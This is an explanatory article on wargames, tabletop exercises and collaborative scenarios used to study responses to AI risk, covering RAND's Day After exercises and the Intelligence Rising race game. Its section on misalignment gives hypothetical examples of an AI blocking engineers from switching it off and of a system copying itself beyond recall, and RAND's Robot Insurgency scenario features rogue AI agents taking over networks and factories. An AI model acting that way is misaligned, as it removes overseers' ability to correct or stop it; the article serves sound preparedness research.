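# Scenario games and collaborative fiction as tools for anticipating responses to AI risk

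## What are scenario games and collaborative fiction, and why are they used on AI risk?

Scenario games are exercises in which people take roles and decide how to respond to an invented event. Collaborative fiction, as planners use it, means stories about the future that several people write together, criticising and revising one another's drafts. Armies have used games to prepare for wars since the nineteenth century, and emergency services use them to prepare for disasters. Since about 2018, researchers, think tanks, governments and AI companies have applied both methods to artificial intelligence. They want to know how officials, firms and the public might respond if an AI system did serious harm, or if somebody built one far more capable than any in use.

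In spring 2025 RAND, an American research organisation that advises the US government, began running one such exercise, called Robot Insurgency. Officials, former officials and analysts played the Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the president in a crisis. A briefer told them that a cyberattack of unknown origin had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. After the players discussed their options, the scenario moved forward a week. The briefer now said the attack had come from AI agents, programs that act without a person directing each step. The agents had spread through networks worldwide and were taking over factories, and their goals were unknown. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario.

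In the first briefing, the attacker might be a government, which Washington could threaten or bargain with. The second briefing rules that out, so the players have to think about an attack with no person in charge of it.

### The formats

Organisers often use "game" and "exercise" for the same event. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US disaster agency, offers a usable scheme. It calls an exercise "discussion-based" if people talk through a problem without sending out staff or vehicles. In seminars and workshops, the simplest kind, participants speak as themselves and no imaginary world reacts to what they say. In a tabletop exercise, they face an imagined emergency, usually in assigned roles, while a facilitator briefs them and steers the discussion. The emergency may stay as first described, or scripted messages may change it along the way. FEMA reserves "game" for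 a more competitive exercise, usually with two or more teams and with rules that depict a real or invented situation.

A wargame has that competition. The British Ministry of Defence, in its *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), acknowledges that there is no generally accepted definition and uses its own: a scenario-based model of warfare in which events and the players' decisions affect each other. NATO lists three ingredients: players who make decisions, friction introduced by the game's mechanics, and feedback. "Warfare" is too narrow for AI, where the rivals may be companies, but the two-way dependence is worth keeping. Robot Insurgency is a tabletop exercise that barely meets this condition, because the rogue agents appear in the second turn whatever the players recommended in the first.

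Matrix games sit between the two. A player proposes an action and argues that it should work, the other players argue that it should not, and an umpire or a dice roll decides whether it does. In one common version, the player rolls two dice and needs seven or more, which happens 58 per cent of the time. Each good argument in favour adds one to the roll and each good objection subtracts one, so an action with one net argument in its favour succeeds 72 per cent of the time, and one with two net objections succeeds 28 per cent of the time. The method needs no detailed model of the world, which suits AI risk because nobody has one, and it rewards the players who argue best.

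Much of a game's content comes from adjudication, which means deciding what happens as a result of the players' actions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a game in which three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended with a bulletin for 2035 reporting that unemployment stood at 17.1 per cent, most people were content, China was about to settle Mars, and sources had confirmed that somebody had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI). Those sources' confidence that the system was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. The facilitator determined the technical progress and the effects of the players' actions, sometimes using a random number generator. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that such results depend heavily on the facilitator's "world model", and they hold a debriefing afterwards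 where players can dispute the rulings.

Stricter rules reduce that dependence but have drawbacks. Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, called free-form games unscientific because nobody can replicate them, but also complained that games with rigid rules often lack substance and prevent players from exploring possibilities the designer left out. One commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, had played two AI games, one lasting 90 minutes and the other more than six hours, and thought they had taught about the same amount. In both, the commenter wanted to be able to trust the simulated world's responses instead of depending on a game master's hurried rulings.

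Some scenarios are written accounts with no players. They describe a course of events to help readers think, and need not be forecasts. RAND has published eight such futures for AGI, including "The Corked Bottle", in which a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt development. A vignette is a shorter, more provisional story of how things might go, told concretely so that others can find the implausible step. Written scenarios and games often inform each other. *AI 2027*, a long scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

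| Format | Who decides | Who settles the outcome | Do players oppose one another? | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar or workshop | Participants, as themselves | Nobody | No | An hour to a day |
| Tabletop exercise | Participants, usually in roles | Facilitator, often from a script | Seldom | Two hours to a day |
| Matrix game | Each player or team in turn | Umpire or dice, after argument | Yes | A few hours |
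| Full wargame | Opposing teams | Umpires, rules, dice or software | Yes | Hours to months |
| Written scenario | Writers | Writers, often after outside comment | No players | Weeks or months of drafting |
| Vignette | Usually one writer | Writer, after criticism | No players | Hours or days |

These figures are rough, and hybrids are common. Wargame Developments (2019), a society of wargame designers, has separate handbook entries for committee games, lawn games and the Muggergame.

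### From Prussian maps to oil prices

Two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote the rules of the modern wargame in the 1820s. The chief of the general staff saw a demonstration in 1824 and introduced it to the army, and other countries copied it. The Ministry of Defence's best British example is a game about a war between Germany and France, which Major General J. M. Grierson ran for five months in 1905. The Admiralty had expected to need 42 ships and seven days to carry the army across the Channel. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and France fell before help arrived. The ministry credits Grierson with the changes of plan that put British troops in the right place in 1914. Much of what the game exposed was a shortage of ships, which staff officers could confirm by counting, but the findings of games about AI can seldom be checked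 so directly.

Admiral Chester Nimitz told the US Naval War College in 1950 that its players had fought the war with Japan so many times, and in so many ways, that nothing in the real war surprised them except the kamikaze attacks, which nobody had visualised. Players can combine ideas in ways that none of them foresaw alone, but they cannot easily come up with a tactic that none of them can imagine.

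By then games had begun to cover political decisions as well as battles. In the 1950s analysts at RAND played governments in political crises, with few fixed rules. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of that work, opens with a 1961 song in which the folk singer Malvina Reynolds mocked the analysts for playing "games about going up in flames". Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, brought the word "scenario" into planning. He used it to mean an invented sequence of events that draws attention to causes and to the points where somebody could have chosen differently. Writing a scenario forces the author to explain step by step how a war would start, which makes gaps in the reasoning hard to hide.

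The oil company Shell took the practice into business. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack and other Shell planners wrote contrasting accounts of the oil market, including one in which the producing countries held back supply and the price rose sharply, and showed them to managers before the embargo of October 1973. Shell's reputation for foresight comes in large part from Wack's own later account, and it is harder to establish how much the stories changed what managers did.

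### Four purposes, and teaching

Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, identifies four purposes for policy games, based on what the sponsor wants to learn. A game can explore a system by showing how people with different knowledge think the parts of a problem connect. It can compare conditions, with designers running it repeatedly and changing one thing to see whether players' decisions change. It can search for new options, which requires rules that allow unusual moves. Or it can evaluate players against a standard of good performance, but nobody yet knows what good performance looks like in an AI emergency.

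A design that suits one purpose may not suit another. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to improve the discussion, which is fine for exploration but would make it harder to compare groups. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published in War on the Rocks, Bartels advised sponsors that broad questions tend to yield topics for further analysis, while focused ones yield more specific hypotheses. Most AI exercises so far have asked broad questions.

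Scenario games are also used for teaching, which Bartels covers in a separate essay. Classroom games range from ten-minute versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other, to role-plays with a part for every student. Bartels warns that games can reinforce wrong lessons, so instructors need to correct them afterwards. A military history teacher can do that from the historical record, but a facilitator has no such record to use when players leave convinced that a rogue AI would bargain, or that it never would.

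### The case for rehearsing AI emergencies

Panda and Reddie (2026) give the usual reason for gaming nuclear war in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*. There are no nuclear wars between states to observe, so strategists study how people reason when a game puts them in one. Large AI emergencies have almost as little precedent, though partial examples exist. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, describes a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. But a person directed that attack, so we can learn little from it about how a government would handle one that no person directed.

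Avin and colleagues take their criteria for when to use role-play from the policy scholar Edward Parson. Role-play suits a problem when outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, when nobody has a good list of the available choices, and when many complex organisations may have to work together. They add two conditions from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, that large changes are likely and that the decision-makers are in conflict. A race between states and companies to build powerful AI meets all these conditions. This shows that simpler methods will struggle, but not that role-play will succeed.

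Smith and colleagues also argue that Washington is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly by legislating in advance, because its effects may be enormous but nobody can say what form they will take. They think policy will more probably develop in response to crises. A government can still prepare for crises it cannot predict. The exercises are meant to identify which judgements officials will need to make, what capabilities they will wish they had, and which playbooks, or advance plans for who does what, should be written now. Organisers collect the answers in an after-action report.

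The argument depends mostly on its premise about crises. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, support that premise with three presidents whose plans were overturned by events: George W. Bush by the September 11 attacks, Barack Obama by the Arab revolutions and Joe Biden by Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Because these examples include only foreign shocks that did upset a president's plans, they do not show that a government could not regulate a domestic industry before a disaster. People who expect policy to come only after a disaster may also put less effort into getting it sooner. According to Axios, AI executives believe that regulation has no chance of passing now, and want to shape the laws that Washington will turn to after a first catastrophe.

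Scenario games about AI risk have spread quickly. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine AGI scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts its total in the hundreds. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 that became *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from the think tank CIGI. OpenAI says its teams also work through scenarios. Girven says RAND's aim is preparedness, not prediction. The Hoover Institution, which is building an archive of wargame data, likewise holds that games can explain how an outcome came about without forecasting it.

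The first doubt about scenario games is that they show only what their players do under premises their designers chose. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) objects to those premises, arguing that cybersecurity debates have long followed a script in which catastrophe is inevitable and the public panics, and that the AI companies' rehearsals repeat it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company does not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

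### AGI, misalignment and control

AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions require human-level performance on every intellectual task, while others stress how quickly the system could become superhuman. The definition players use can determine how an exercise goes. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, a US company claims to have already reached AGI and asks Washington for immediate help, so the players' advice depends on what they think the company has built.

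A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. It need not be hostile or conscious. For example, an AI that a company has told to keep a service running might block engineers from switching the AI off, because that would interrupt the service.

Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Misalignment can cause it, but each can occur without the other. For example, engineers may catch a misaligned system in testing and shut it down, while a system that does exactly what a criminal asked may copy itself so widely that nobody, including the criminal, can recall it. Organisers sometimes use the term more broadly. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control draws on 26 games, each built on one of five scenarios, two of which concern energy, and considers the possible collapse of social legitimacy and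 economic stability as well as technical control.

Assumed control is the premise that people can direct, correct or stop the AI. Designers sometimes write it into the rules, and players sometimes adopt it without noticing. People who ask which country will reach AGI first, and what it will do with its lead, usually assume that the winner can control the system. The choice of roles can also imply control. Avin and colleagues built a version of their game for eight players: a president and a defence chief each for China and the United States, and a chief executive and a head of the AI laboratory each for Tencent and Alphabet. AI is a tree of technologies that the players unlock by rolling dice, and nobody speaks or acts for it. Other designers include an AI player, a person who takes the AI's role. In *A Crisis Simulation Changed How I Think About AI Risk*, a participant recalls sitting across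 a conference table from the US President and the Chief of Staff, about to play a rogue AI.

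## What happens when teams play out a race to build advanced AI?

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams run governments and technology companies as they compete to build advanced AI over a decade or so. It grew out of the role-plays that Avin and colleagues described in 2020. The players decide who builds powerful systems, how quickly and how carefully. Nobody plays the AI, and a dice roll at the end determines whether those systems are safe.

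Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had the idea in 2017. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, he was visiting the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and joined a three-person role-play about AI that ended badly. He and his collaborators then spent about two years running games with hardly any rules, at more than 30 events for groups of 3 to 70 people. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. The organisers asked them to be realistic but not timid, so about one action in ten should be something the player gave only a 10 per cent chance of happening in real life.

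A single game could touch on espionage, religion and the supply of computer chips, and the games had so little in common that Avin and colleagues struggled to see patterns across them. From 2019 they gave the game fixed teams, scores and a system for research, which made games easier to compare but also built the designers' beliefs into every one.

### Teams, scores and technologies

The standard game has four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and one large technology company from each country, usually Alphabet or Microsoft and Tencent or Baidu. The designers tried adding other teams early on, but players who could neither do advanced AI research nor regulate it had little to do and seldom changed the outcome.

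Each team has scores for soft power (influence over opinion and other actors), hard power (military strength), cyber power (hacking and defence against it) and budget. Teams also have "AI talent", which in this game means researchers, data and computing power combined.

Players spend talent on a technology tree, a chart in which some inventions have to come before others. The online version, which the team began testing in April 2020, has two lanes, one for systems that model language and the world and one for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex surroundings. The tree has four levels, with two possible inventions at the top. One is AGI, which the designers define more narrowly than most people do, as a single agent pursuing goals. The other is comprehensive AI services, a large collection of specialised systems that can together do what a general one could. The designers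 call both radically transformative AI because they expect changes on the scale of farming or the steam engine.

Inventions on the way up the technology tree can bring "concerns", prewritten harmful side effects that players may spend actions to reduce. The facilitator also tracks global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10. The game's briefing slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, give two ways to win. A team can get one of its scores three points ahead of the next highest and keep it there for a full turn, or safely develop a technology from the top of the tree. Everybody loses if stability reaches zero or if anybody develops a top-level technology without enough safety measures.

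### One turn

Each turn represents two years and takes about half an hour to play. The teams negotiate, then each chooses two policy actions and assigns all its talent to research without knowing what the others have chosen. At least one action must be public. The designers limited teams to two actions to make attention scarce. A US team that uses one to help its president win re-election, for example, has only one left for everything else.

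The following opening turn is invented, but the cards and the dice rule come from the game. The teams go to separate tables and spend ten minutes getting into character and agreeing on a strategy. Alphabet assigns three units of talent to a technology called General Language Model. It publicly opens a research office in Europe and secretly strengthens its cyber defences. The US team offers more visas to AI researchers and privately asks Alphabet to work on weapons. China publicly calls for talks on AI safety and secretly tries to break into Alphabet's network. Tencent puts its talent into the same technology as Alphabet, sets up university scholarships, and endorses China's call.

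The facilitator then resolves everything at once. A research project gets one die for each unit of talent, and each five or six counts as a success. If one success is enough, Alphabet's three dice give it a 70 per cent chance. It rolls a two, a four and a five, so the project succeeds. The card adds a unit of talent and makes two other cards available: Prompt Continuation, a product that adds to the budget, and Automated Propaganda, a capability that adds soft power. China's break-in also succeeds. The facilitator privately tells the Chinese team what it has stolen and tells Alphabet nothing. In the facilitator's description of the world two years later, automated propaganda is already a concern and global stability has fallen from 7 to 6.

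Next turn the Alphabet team will have four dice instead of three. Each advance makes later ones more likely, so a team that falls behind tends to stay behind unless it can recruit, steal or sabotage, and any talent it assigns to safety can't help it catch up.

Players can propose any policy, so the facilitator has a lot of discretion and must decide on the spot which scores matter, how many dice to allow, and what a success means. An attempt to nationalise a company, for instance, went differently depending on who was running the game.

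### The safety roll

A game of about four hours usually covers ten to fourteen years and ends when a team builds a top-level system. The team can then deploy it or wait. If the team deploys, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe, with odds that depend on the safety research behind it and the facilitator's judgement. Several teams often build one in the same final turn. Each rolls separately, and if any system is unsafe, the story ends badly for everyone.

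Under that rule, the number of teams matters a great deal. The game has no standard odds, so the figures here are only illustrations. If three teams each deploy a system with a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 per cent. The table applies the same multiplication to other cases.

| Who deploys (illustrative odds) | Chance that every system is safe |
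|---|---|
| One team, 70% safe | 70% |
| Two teams, each 70% safe | 49% |
| Three teams, each 70% safe | 34% |
| Three teams, one 95% safe and two 70% safe | 47% |
| Three teams, each 90% safe | 73% |

Having one very careful team improves the world's chances only from 34 to 47 per cent, because the outcome still depends on the other two teams. Raising all three teams' chances to 90 per cent helps far more, which is the argument for sharing safety research even with a rival.

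With the same numbers, a player might not want to wait. Suppose two rivals are certain to deploy, and each deployment has a 70 per cent chance of going well. If a third team holds back, the world has a 49 per cent chance of a good ending, but the team cannot win because it has no invention. If it also deploys, the world's chance falls to 34 per cent, but the team is among the winners if the ending is good. A player will therefore deploy if they want to win, but hold back if they care mainly about the imaginary world.

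Separate rolls also assume that each system's safety is independent of the others'. Real companies borrow one another's methods, so their systems might well be safe or unsafe together. If that were always true of the three systems, the chance that all were safe would be 70 per cent, the same as for one. Multiplying the chances therefore probably exaggerates the danger of having several developers with similar methods, though a flaw they shared would affect all of them.

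### Forty-three games

The main evidence about how people play comes from the game's own facilitators. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher each ran 15 to 20 of the games, some of them together. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had run none, and he led the exercise that collected the facilitators' memories. He reminded them of their games using forms they had filled in afterwards, but they had completed forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the material is recollection. Each facilitator then wrote separately about what policymakers need to know, what kept happening in play, and how their own views had changed, and the three worked together to sort the answers into groups.

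Most games had 8 to 12 players, though those at conferences had 20 to 60. The groups included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count 38 games for existing groups, 22 paid and 17 free, which adds up to 39. The list of games in their appendix shows that one of the 22 paid games was held at a conference, which explains the difference. The other 21 games on the list were free.

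The facilitators sorted recurring events into twelve patterns. Among the most common was the theft of research secrets or model weights, the numbers an AI system learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it. The facilitators were surprised by how often one bloc led in cyber power late in the game while the other led in research. The team leading in research could then lose its advantage in the last few minutes, sometimes after a company and a government had pooled their defences. Under the rules, such a theft can also increase the number of teams making a safety roll. Players could build up cyber power in secret, whereas military build-ups were usually visible, and the facilitators thought this might be why cyber power destabilised the game more.

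Company teams spent time persuading both governments that safety mattered, but put most of their talent into advancing faster up the technology tree. As they neared the top, they rushed to do the missing safety research or tried to get governments to pay for it. Some signed a treaty against risky research and continued it in secret. Government teams could have responded with strict audits of the companies, but rarely made audits a priority.

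Government teams tended to react to the most recent invention. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or nearing the top of the technology tree. Stability could be down to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Governments that acted firmly early on sometimes lost interest and moved to other goals. The US team also faced an election every two turns, which the facilitator decided by rolling dice after considering the economy, unrest and foreign interference. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted earlier agreements, though how much depended on how the players portrayed the new president.

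Teams divided by nationality without being told to. The players running China and its technology company often sat at one table for most of the game and planned together. The US government had to win its companies over, often by offering something in return, and they went behind its back much more often than Chinese companies did with their government. Towards the end, the US government would typically form a partnership with a company, and the company kept the final decision about deployment.

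Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the most advanced systems jointly, and someone usually broke it. In one online game, according to its players, the United States led the way over six game years to a treaty that stopped most research on new capabilities, with Washington policing Alphabet and Beijing policing Tencent. China, meanwhile, had been using secret actions to build up its cyber power and was close to winning the game that way. To prevent a Chinese win, the US players agreed to ignore Alphabet's work on cyber weapons. Alphabet openly pursued AGI instead. Its player reasoned that other companies were still advancing and that Alphabet had done the most safety work. China attacked the company's headquarters and servers, the United States responded with nuclear weapons, and a Chinese-led coalition won.

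This game ended when one side attacked to stop the other's project, as did quite a few other games. The side that is behind has a reason to attack when its rival is about to deploy, because it may expect to live under the winner's values permanently. The facilitators say running the game has made them more afraid of a real war over AI. They now think rival states would need to guarantee each other's independence before either could deploy safely. They have also become more willing to accept China winning the race if Western states could keep their autonomy, since they consider that much better than a catastrophe.

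In about a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, mainly because it needed computing power. The fighting slowed Western companies considerably but did not stop AI progress.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the leading team the option of delaying deployment because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Many players on these teams already knew about AI risk and had argued for safety during the game. In the online game just described, China did spend years checking its system before deploying it fully, but by then it had defeated its rivals.

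In almost every game that went well, at least one team championed safety. Teams did better when they built trust early, shared safety research, or paused before anyone reached the top level. Some players seem to have been able to pause earlier even though they would not have stopped at the last step, when a rival might be about to overtake them. Even when everyone kept a treaty, the game usually ended with a safety roll, because agreeing to be careful doesn't mean anyone has solved the technical problem.

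### How much the rules decide

The designers built some of the twelve patterns into the AI race game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that they made the game so that companies race ahead and cause trouble unless governments act first. When companies then outpace governments, that confirms the rule works but teaches us little about real regulators. The players do choose how to respond, and government teams seldom plan for the next round, even though the same cycle of invention and trouble repeats several times in a game.

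Other patterns also stem from a rule or a facilitator's ruling. If the US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator makes it pass extra rolls for opposition in Congress and challenges in court. Nationalisation is therefore harder in America in the game partly because the facilitators already believed, reasonably, that it is. After a treaty, the facilitator may ask each team in secret whether it wants to comply or defect. Defection is easier if the players put little work into verification. The question reminds players that they can cheat, and may prompt some of the cheating.

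Nobody instructed the Chinese teams to merge, so the players chose to do so. Most of the players came from Europe and North America, however, and the facilitators noticed that many were uncomfortable playing Chinese leaders. The facilitators also doubt that confident players were accurate, since even American players had trouble switching between a Democratic president and a Republican one. The Chinese side often behaved more consistently and cautiously than the American one, which is evidence of how Western players imagine the Chinese government.

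The failure to delay is harder to explain away. Thirty-nine of the 43 games included at least some players who worked on AI or were training to, and the five conference games all took place at events for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible and often worry about AI. If anything, such players should have been more willing than real executives to stop. But they were near the end of a four-hour game that they could win, and a bad roll led only to a gloomy closing speech. One of the US players in the online game felt pressure to help Alphabet win rather than let China win, and wished the rules had allowed everybody to win together. A version with such a rule would help separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of wanting to win a game. Without it, the result shows that knowing about a danger does not by itself make people stop in a competition,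 but it falls well short of predicting what any company would do.

The study also relies on only three facilitators, who designed the game, ran it, supplied the data and wrote the paper. They shared lessons with each other throughout, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits, add that the three are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and ask other teams to build their own games and compare results.

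In 2019 and 2020 the designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly so that players would recognise the politics of the time. Avin and colleagues told players about this bias in every debriefing. By 2024 the designers had concluded that the game's timetable was more accurate than their own estimates. The game was less accurate about who would lead. It gives the main parts to giant companies and brings in start-ups only as shocks from outside, although by 2024 start-ups such as OpenAI were producing many of the best systems. The designers had picked Microsoft as a team mainly because of its 2019 investment in OpenAI.

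### What players learn, and the newer games

The designers describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching game, so its effect on players matters as much as the patterns in how games unfold. The facilitators had the impression that players can change their minds substantially. Players arrived fairly sure of how AI would develop and left less sure, and many came to take cyber security and computing power more seriously. Discussion usually moved from privacy and biased algorithms in the first turns to catastrophe in the later ones. Some of that shift would happen whatever the players believed, because technologies later in the game's technology tree are more dangerous. Players often rejected the idea that a single company could grow rich enough to dominate everyone else, even though the East India Company is a partial precedent.

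These are impressions from people who like the game and know its players. CSER says that organisers survey participants before and after they play, and that publications based on the surveys were to follow shortly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also promised to publish separate research based on surveys and interviews "in due course". Their own study does not measure what players learned or whether they retained it.

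In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which reflects newer research on how to govern the most advanced AI. They left games with this feature out of the study. Comparing games with and without it could help explain why government teams are slow. The problem may be hard, or few people may be able to invent a good regulation in half an hour. If ready-made policies made the teams faster, the second explanation would be more plausible.

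Technology Strategy Roleplay, a British charity, took over the game's materials in 2024. *Science 2030*, by Brammer, Vora and colleagues, reports that the game has had more than 250 participants from governments, technology companies, think tanks and elsewhere. Google DeepMind has since designed its own game with the charity's help, also called Science 2030, about how AI may change science over five years. It has roles for policymakers, funders, university researchers and company laboratories, whose incentives and timetables differ. SXSW London's conference listing *Decision-Making at the Edge* names DeepMind, the charity and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder, as presenters of Science 2030.

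RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about national leaders who must develop AGI and integrate it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. Because the game focuses on relations between states, it could provide some of the outside comparison that Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for, at least on treaties and on attacks by a state that is losing the race.

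Most players of Intelligence Rising have not held the jobs they acted out. In March 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*) that he would like to run the game for people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration, to help them see that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination.

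## What do officials do when an exercise puts them in an AI emergency?

In RAND's exercises on AI emergencies, analysts and some people who have held senior government jobs sit as a committee for two hours, hear about one emergency, and advise the president. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, players run a country for ten simulated years and try to beat rivals. RAND's players spend much of their time asking questions that nobody in the room can answer, such as who is responsible, whether things are bad enough to count as a crisis, and whether the company that built the AI is right about what it can do.

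### The Day After method

The format takes its name from exercises on nuclear weapons that RAND ran for the US Air Force in the early 1990s. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes teams that had to make policy after an imagined nuclear attack on the United States, an ally or another country. One series dealt with a Soviet Union that had lost central control of its arsenal. RAND repeated the games many times, partly to learn which opinions were likely to dominate the debate in Washington. Starting after the disaster also made players think about what could have been done the day before.

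In 1995 RAND used the method again, this time for attacks on computer networks. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six sessions, held between January and June, about a conflict in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia. The designers revised the exercise as they went.

The AI version, which Smith and colleagues describe in their account of Robot Insurgency, needs ten to sixteen people and no preparation. Some groups speak as themselves about a problem in their own field. Others play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, with a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Each player represents an office, such as the State Department or the Treasury, but needn't imitate anyone who has run it.

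In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee from invented intelligence reports and public information. The players ask questions, discuss the government's goals, review options prepared by their imaginary staff, and make a recommendation. The scenario then jumps forward in time, and the expert briefs them again. Usually the crisis has worsened, though sometimes it has only taken an unexpected turn. After a second discussion, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their earlier advice. Some sessions add "backcasting", in which players start from the crisis and work backwards to what could have prevented or softened it.

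The crisis in RAND's exercise happens twelve to eighteen months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. Players cannot assume that power companies have fixed their security by then or that relations with Beijing have improved. RAND chose this interval because AI was improving quickly. The short interval also lets officials draw on what they know about how their departments work now.

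If sixteen people shared a two-hour session equally, each would have seven and a half minutes, even without the briefings. A session can show what experienced people want to know first, but it leaves little time to work out a plan in detail.

Players in RAND's Day After sessions face no opposing team. China appears only in the briefings, and RAND writes the scenario in advance. If the committee recommends threatening Beijing, nobody responds for Beijing, so the session can't show whether the threat would have worked. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a Chinese team could steal Alphabet's research, and the other teams had to deal with the consequences. RAND leaves the question of how states might respond to one another to Tsunami.

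The committee also has no limit on how much it can request. A team in Intelligence Rising could take two policy actions a turn and had to neglect everything else. A Day After committee can ask for faster intelligence, tougher power grids and a private line to the Chinese government in one afternoon. Its requests show more about what officials want than about what they would give up to get it.

A notetaker records the main issues in the discussion, the capabilities and playbooks players wished they had, and any needs the discussion only implied. RAND analysts compare the notes from several sessions and write the after-action report. In Robot Insurgency, players asked whether they could shut down the most dangerous robots and control systems without shutting down all of them. The analysts inferred that the government needs to know which systems are in use and have a way to work with the companies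 behind them, and that it might need off switches in the machines. A capability on one of RAND's lists can therefore be an analyst's interpretation of a question rather than a player's request.

Some of the groups in these exercises included few officials. Current or former members of the US government filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency sessions, and seven of those people were or had been principals, the most senior rank. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. One group of eleven consisted entirely of past and present officials, while a group of twelve had a single government staffer and nine junior analysts. Smith and colleagues looked first for people whose current or most recent office dealt with AI policy, then for people from agencies that AGI might affect, and then followed up recommendations and expressions of interest. The resulting players were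 a mixture of AI specialists and generalists, as on a real committee, but they probably already took the subject more seriously than their colleagues did.

### Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which a committee has to decide what to do about claims it cannot check. The first briefing reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within twelve months. The second reports that a leading American company has passed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and that the company wants direct government support.

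Both briefings depend on technical claims. China's deadline is alarming only if a large sum of money can produce AGI in a year, and the company's request is urgent only if its threshold measures what the company thinks it measures. The company also benefits if the US government believes its claim. Players said the government needed its own understanding of the most advanced AI at home and abroad, and an established way of dealing with the firms that build it.

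Participants disagreed about how much it would matter if China developed AGI first. Some thought AGI would give whoever had it a lasting lead. They favoured a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that would help American developers but could make a confrontation with China more dangerous. Others doubted that being first would bring a lasting lead, and had less reason to accept those risks.

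Predd and colleagues found that these disagreements arose because players defined AGI differently, which changed how much time they thought there was to act. Two players could therefore agree on every fact in the briefing and still give opposite advice. A player who takes AGI to mean software that can do any office job might expect companies to need months or years to adopt it, leaving the government time to hold hearings, commission tests and consult its allies. A player who takes it to mean a system that will soon far surpass people might think a month of hearings would use up all the time there is.

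Players also disagreed about whether falling behind China was a greater danger than threats to humanity. Those who thought it was wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Part of this disagreement is about whether AI can be controlled, since a lead is only worth having if the leader can direct what it has built.

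In Intelligence Rising, no leading team accepted the facilitator's offer to delay deployment, but some players in Two Moonshots were willing to recommend giving up an advantage. The difference in format alone could explain this, because a player who advises restraint in Two Moonshots does not then see a rival win.

Players debated what was slowing the American companies down. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw a case for letting the companies use proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Giving them that access would tie the government closely to firms whose claims it could not yet verify.

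The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions of Cyber Surprise, an exercise that RAND ran in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. China has the lead at the start. American intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which finds and repairs software faults. American spies had been using such faults to get into Chinese networks and are now losing that access. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telephone networks, and Taiwan suffers disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that Beijing is responsible.

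Many players wanted to escalate. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access before it vanished, and some suggested stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it". Each repaired fault closes a way in, so waiting for better evidence could mean losing the chance to act. The players had little reliable information about what LING MAO could do or how advanced comparable American systems were.

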